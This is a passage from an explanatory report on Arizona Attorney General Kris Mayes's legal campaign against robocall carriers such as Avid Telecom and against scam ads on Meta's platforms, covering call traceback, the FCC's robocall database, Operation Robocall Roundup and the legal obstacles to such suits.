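Bulk calls are also much easier to investigate. Kramer needed a broadcasting company to reach thousands of voters in one evening, and the company he used, Voice Broadcasting, had his name, his instructions and the audio file. Lingo identified Life, which identified Voice Broadcasting. A scammer calling one family doesn't need to hire anyone and would ignore a rule requiring consent. The TCPA is more useful against someone who sends the same cloned celebrity voice to thousands of phones, because he needs companies to carry his calls and each call is a separate violation.

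## Can phone companies and social media platforms be made to answer for scams?

At the June 2026 town hall in Duncan, Mayes said the Arizona Consumer Fraud Act offers a "possible avenue" for going after telecom and social media companies that ignore fraud against older people. Gila Valley Central reported that she wanted to hold the companies responsible because the scammers are usually overseas. She said the companies have "deep pockets" and could do more to stop the fraud, and that she was discussing the issue with other states' attorneys general.

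By then, Mayes had spent three years suing a phone company over scam calls. Against Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, she had only written letters and issued a public warning about scam ads. Both kinds of company can argue that someone else told the lie. To win, Mayes has to show that the company itself did something wrong, such as carrying a scammer's calls after learning what they were.

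### How investigators trace a call

A robocall usually passes through several voice providers. In *State of Arizona, et al., v. Michael D Lansky L.L.C., et al* (2024), a ruling in Mayes's phone company case, the judge in the U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona described the route as a series of "hops". The caller's provider hands the call to one or more intermediate providers, and a terminating provider delivers it. A call from abroad enters the US network through a gateway provider.

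Traceback follows this route backward. Investigators ask the company that delivered a suspicious call which company handed it over, then repeat the question with each earlier company until they reach the caller or the point where the call entered the network. This works even when the caller ID is spoofed, because each provider knows which company sent it the call. The phone industry's Industry Traceback Group traces the calls and notifies the companies along the route. A robocaller normally plays the same message to thousands of people, so one traced call can expose a whole campaign. The notices also help in court, since a company that has received hundreds of them can hardly deny knowing that scammers use its network.

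The FCC's Robocall Mitigation Database is meant to keep bad providers off the phone network. Before carrying calls, a provider must file information about its business and its steps against illegal robocalls, and other providers may accept calls only from companies in the database, according to *Attorney General Raoul Pushes Federal Government to Improve Robocall Mitigation Database* (Illinois Attorney General's Office, 2026). Removal therefore cuts a company off from the US phone network.

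But companies could easily get into the database. In November 2024, Mayes and 46 other attorneys general told the FCC that the database had become an "unmonitored loophole". *Attorney General Mayes Urges FCC to Strengthen Process to Block Robocallers*, from the Arizona Attorney General's Office, explains that nobody checked the information companies filed, and that companies faced no real consequences for false filings. The attorneys general asked the FCC to check the filings and to block companies that broke the rules.

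Two years later, in November 2026, Mayes and 48 other attorneys general were still urging the FCC to vet each filing before listing a provider and to make it harder for removed companies to be listed again. They also supported FCC proposals to require providers to prove they are solvent and to tighten the rules for their mandatory plans against robocalls.

### The suit against Avid Telecom

In May 2023, Mayes and 48 other attorneys general sued Avid Telecom, an Arizona company that carries calls over the internet, along with its owner, Michael Lansky, and its vice president, Stacey Reeves. According to Cheddar, they alleged Avid had placed over 7.5 billion robocalls to numbers on the national Do Not Call Registry. Mayes said nearly 197 million robocalls had gone to Arizona numbers in about four years. Some of the calls were about Social Security, Medicare or car warranties, and more than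 8.4 million appeared to come from government agencies, police or private companies.

Avid's lawyer replied that the company followed the law and that no court or regulator had ever found that it carried unlawful calls. The states have since alleged that Avid sent or tried to send more than 24 billion scam calls and continued after at least 329 warnings, according to *Court Rejects Avid Telecom's Attempts to Dismiss Illegal Robocalls Case* from the Arizona Attorney General's Office.

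The states accuse Avid of doing much more than carrying calls. They say it sold thousands of phone numbers to a robocaller named John Spiller, arranged for his calls to continue if the FCC shut down his business, and hid him from the traceback investigators. Spiller testified that Lansky personally helped him with the content of his messages.

Avid asked the judge to dismiss the case. One of its main arguments was that it is a common carrier, a company that serves all customers alike and lets them send whatever messages they choose. The TCPA does not apply to a common carrier that merely transmits a call, much as a postal service isn't liable for a fraudulent letter. Courts have disagreed for years about whether internet phone companies qualify. In May 2024 the judge refused to decide the question before both sides had gathered evidence about how Avid dealt with its customers. Spiller's testimony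 could matter a great deal here, because a company that helps write a message is not merely transmitting it.

Avid also argued that it wasn't liable under the TCPA because it had never "initiated" a call. The judge rejected this argument using the same FCC test that the New Hampshire court later applied to the fake Biden calls. The Supreme Court's 2025 decision on FCC interpretations could therefore weaken this part of the ruling too.

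The states' claim under the Telemarketing Sales Rule, a federal rule against deceptive and abusive telemarketing, avoids that problem. The rule forbids giving "substantial assistance" to a telemarketer while knowing, or deliberately avoiding learning, that the telemarketer is breaking it. Avid could therefore violate the rule without initiating any calls, although the common-carrier defense might defeat this claim too.

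The ruling shows why the states rely more on call records and traceback notices than on complaints from the public. One Avid customer allegedly made 55 million car-warranty calls to numbers with Arizona area codes, but investigators matched those calls to federal complaints from only 246 Arizonans. Reeves's lawyers cited the small number in her defense, but the judge held that it did not affect whether she could be sued in Arizona.

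Avid does not obviously have the deep pockets Mayes described in Duncan. Law360's *Arizona, State of et al v. Michael D Lansky LLC et al* notes that the damages could exceed $1 trillion, which no voice provider could pay. The claims against Lansky and Reeves personally may therefore matter, and the judge let them continue because both had allegedly taken part in the illegal conduct. The states also cited a few small purchases, including lodging for a bachelor party, as evidence that Lansky had mixed his own money with the company's, but the judge found this insufficient.

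More than three years after the suit began, the two sides were still gathering evidence. In July 2026 the court refused to let Avid question Maryland's representatives under oath about facts that the lead states could cover, according to *DISCOVERY DENIED!* (The Dame, 2026), a post on a blog about TCPA lawsuits. The order spares most of the states time and expense, but not Arizona, one of the four lead states. Searches found no later ruling, settlement or trial.

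The Avid case is about robocalls in general. The 2024 ruling refers to "artificial" voices because the TCPA does, but it does not mention AI or cloned voices. The Arizona calls that Mayes counted ended in January 2023, before the AI voice scams that prompted her first alert.

### Operation Robocall Roundup

A warning letter is much faster than a lawsuit. In August 2025, Mayes and the other members of the Anti-Robocall Task Force wrote to 37 mostly small voice providers. The Arizona Attorney General's Office reported in *Attorney General Mayes Launches Operation Robocall Roundup* that each had failed to answer traceback requests, register in the FCC's database or submit a plan against illegal robocalls.

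Mayes accused the companies of "knowingly" letting scam calls through. A missing plan is easy to prove, but it doesn't show that a company knew about any particular scam. The task force also notified 99 other providers that they were accepting calls from the 37 companies. That may have put more pressure on those small companies than the letters did, because they need other providers to deliver their calls.

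In December 2025 Mayes reported in her office's *Attorney General Mayes Begins Phase 2 of Operation Robocall Roundup* that 13 of the 37 companies were no longer in the database and 19 had stopped appearing in tracebacks. At least four providers had also dropped high-risk customers. These results are encouraging, but the letters may not be the only cause. Before the letters went out, the FCC had announced that it would remove seven of the companies. The 13 and the 19 may also overlap, since a company that can't pass on calls should soon disappear from tracebacks. A company can also disappear because its owners have started another under a new name. In late October 2026, more than a year after the letters, the FCC was still ordering six of the 37 to fix their protections or risk losing access to the network.

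The second phase began in December 2025 and targeted four of the largest voice providers in the country. Much of their business is carrying calls for other providers, so they can block many small providers at once. For example, an Inteliquent employee sent Reeves a breakdown of where Avid's traffic was going, which suggests that Inteliquent carried some of Avid's calls.

Mayes's office published these figures for the four companies:

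| Company | Traceback notices since 2019 | Estimated fake Amazon and Apple robocalls | Estimated fake Social Security and IRS robocalls |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Inteliquent | 9,712 | 450 million | 1.425 billion |
| Lumen | 7,265 | 261.5 million | 886.2 million |
| Peerless | 5,662 | 210.7 million | 585.3 million |
| Bandwidth | 3,060 | 162.7 million | 301 million |

The estimates in the third column cover three years, and those in the last column cover three to four. Adding the companies' figures together could count some calls more than once, because a call can pass through several companies. The figures can't be used to tell whether these four are worse than other carriers, because the office did not publish how many calls each handles in total. The notices are stronger evidence, since each was about a specific suspicious call and Inteliquent received nearly four a day on average.

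The letters accused the companies of violating the Telemarketing Sales Rule, the TCPA and the Truth in Caller ID Act, according to Orrick's *States' anti-robocall task force issues warning letters to four voice service providers* (2025). WFAE's *AG Jackson warns major voice providers in next phase of robocall crackdown* (2025) reported that North Carolina's attorney general, Jeff Jackson, gave them one month to comply. The letters were warnings rather than court orders, and in its letter to Lumen, the Anti-Robocall Multistate Litigation Task Force (2025) called the traffic "suspected illegal" and described its investigation as ongoing.

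Searches turned up no public reply from any of the four companies. When the Illinois Attorney General's Office summarized the operation 11 months later, it listed no results for the second phase.

As in the Avid case, the task force did not show that any of these calls used AI voices. A scammer needs only an ordinary recording to fake a Social Security call. A provider that carries a single call from a fake grandson has probably had no warning, so it would be hard to accuse the provider of knowingly helping the scammer.

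### Have robocalls declined?

Some of the doubts about the operation rest on evidence that can't show whether it worked. The Washington Examiner's *Arizona AG fights robocalls but the spam continues* (2025) cited YouMail, a company that sells protection from unwanted calls, which counted more than 4.3 billion robocalls to Americans in July 2025. That was 3% fewer than in June and the third monthly fall in a row, but YouMail's chief executive said that 2025 was still on pace to exceed 2024 by 9%. The count shows how big the problem was before the operation began, since the task force sent its letters in August. It also includes legal robocalls, such as appointment reminders.

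A more recent figure, published in September 2026, isn't much more useful. As 49 attorneys general asked the FCC for stricter rules on how providers vet the companies that send them calls, Eastwood (2026) reported in *Attorney General Jeff Jackson Leads Bipartisan Coalition Pushing Federal Government to Strengthen* that Americans had received more than 29.6 billion scam robocalls in 2025. *Oregon Joins 48 States Urging FCC For Robocall Protections* (720 The Voice, 2026) gives nearly 30 billion for scam calls and texts together, so it isn't clear what the 29.6 billion includes. The 2025 total also covers months both before and after the first letters, and it can't be compared directly with YouMail's count.

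A better test would compare the number of scam robocalls in 2026 with the number in the same months of 2025. Even then, a drop could have other causes, such as better call blocking or scammers switching to texts and social media.

### Scam ads on Meta's platforms

AI plays a much clearer part in Mayes's complaints about social media. In 2025 she was one of 42 state and territorial attorneys general who urged Meta to act against ads for investment scams. That December she also backed a letter about AI-made ads for weight-loss products. Hoodline's *AG Mayes and Nationwide Coalition Demand Meta Crack Down* (2025) describes one ad with an AI-generated model who had supposedly lost 208 pounds in three weeks. Other ads showed medical professionals who didn't exist. The attorneys general wanted Meta to label AI-generated content more clearly and to accept US ads for weight-loss drugs only if the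 Food and Drug Administration had approved the drugs.

In a 2026 alert, *Attorney General Mayes Warns Arizonans of Investment Scams on Meta Platforms*, the Arizona Attorney General's Office then warned the public directly about "pump and dump" scams that begin with an ad on Facebook or Instagram. The ad uses the face of someone familiar, such as Kevin O'Leary of *Shark Tank*, without permission. People who click on it end up in a WhatsApp group, where fake experts persuade them to buy a particular stock or cryptocurrency. Their purchases push up the price, the scammers sell, and the price collapses. Mayes said that Meta "must do more" and asked victims to report to her office.

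Several other attorneys general issued similar warnings in April 2026. The Consumer Federation of America welcomed them in *CFA Applauds AG Warning About Scams on Meta Platforms, Urges Direct Action* (2026), but Ben Winters, the group's director of AI and privacy, urged the attorneys general to go beyond tips and sue Meta. The federation itself sued Meta in Washington, D.C., the same month, according to KTVU's *Meta scam ad lawsuit alleges company profited billions while misleading users* (2026).

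Winters has a good argument. A phone company normally doesn't know what callers say, but Meta stores the ads it is paid to show and can examine them. There is also evidence that Meta knew about the problem. The Miami Herald, covering a lawsuit by California's Santa Clara County, described internal Meta documents obtained by Reuters. The documents included estimates that users saw 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day and that these ads brought in $7 billion a year.

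Meta spokesperson Andy Stone said the company had removed more than 159 million scam ads in the past year and expanded its checks on advertisers, according to *Rhode Island Sues Meta Over Alleged Tolerance for Scam Advertising* (Horwitz and Paul, 2026). Meta has also sued advertisers over celebrity-impersonation scams, The Next Web reports in *Santa Clara County sues Meta over scam ads on Facebook and Instagram*. The removals don't disprove the internal estimate of 15 billion, which counts every time a user saw a scam ad rather than the number of separate ads. Meta could remove 159 million ads and still show the rest billions of times.

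### Could Mayes use the Consumer Fraud Act?

The Act's merchandise requirement is hard to meet when a fake grandson begs for money, but it should be little problem in a case about investment ads. Mayes's main obstacle would be Section 230, a 1996 federal law that stops courts from treating a platform as the "publisher or speaker" of what other people post. It overrides conflicting state laws, and courts have applied it to paid ads. If Mayes sued Meta just for showing a scammer's deepfake, Meta would reply that only the scammer is responsible.

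Mayes would have a better chance if she sued over what Meta itself said or did. In *Calise v. Meta* (2024), the federal appeals court that covers Arizona let Facebook users sue Meta for allegedly breaking its promise to act against scam ads. Section 230 also doesn't protect a platform from liability for content it helped create.

Rhode Island's attorney general, Peter Neronha, used both ideas when he sued Meta in October 2026. He accused the company of helping to create scam ads while assuring users it was working to protect them. Meta called the suit "unfounded". The day before, a judge had ordered Meta to pay New Mexico $25 billion after a jury found it had misled consumers about data privacy. That case wasn't about scams, but it shows how much a company can be made to pay for its own misleading statements.

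It is less clear how the Act would work against a phone company. Mayes could argue that selling service to a known robocaller is an unfair practice, and phone service counts as merchandise. But a carrier that says nothing to the victim hasn't obviously deceived anyone, and it could again claim to be a common carrier. The Avid ruling offers little guidance, since the judge let the claims under state consumer laws continue largely because Avid had stopped contesting them.

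Mayes has sued social media companies over other matters. She sued TikTok over harm to young people, according to her office's *Attorney General Mayes Sues TikTok for Harming Arizona Youth*. In August 2026 she joined a $17.1 billion settlement with Meta, mainly over features that allegedly addicted children. Her office's *Attorney General Mayes Announces Largest Big Tech Settlement in History* puts Arizona's share at about $223 million. But Neronha's case was the first by any state against Meta over scams, so Mayes had not brought one by late October 2026. The August settlement probably doesn't prevent her from suing, because Rhode Island had joined it too and still sued.
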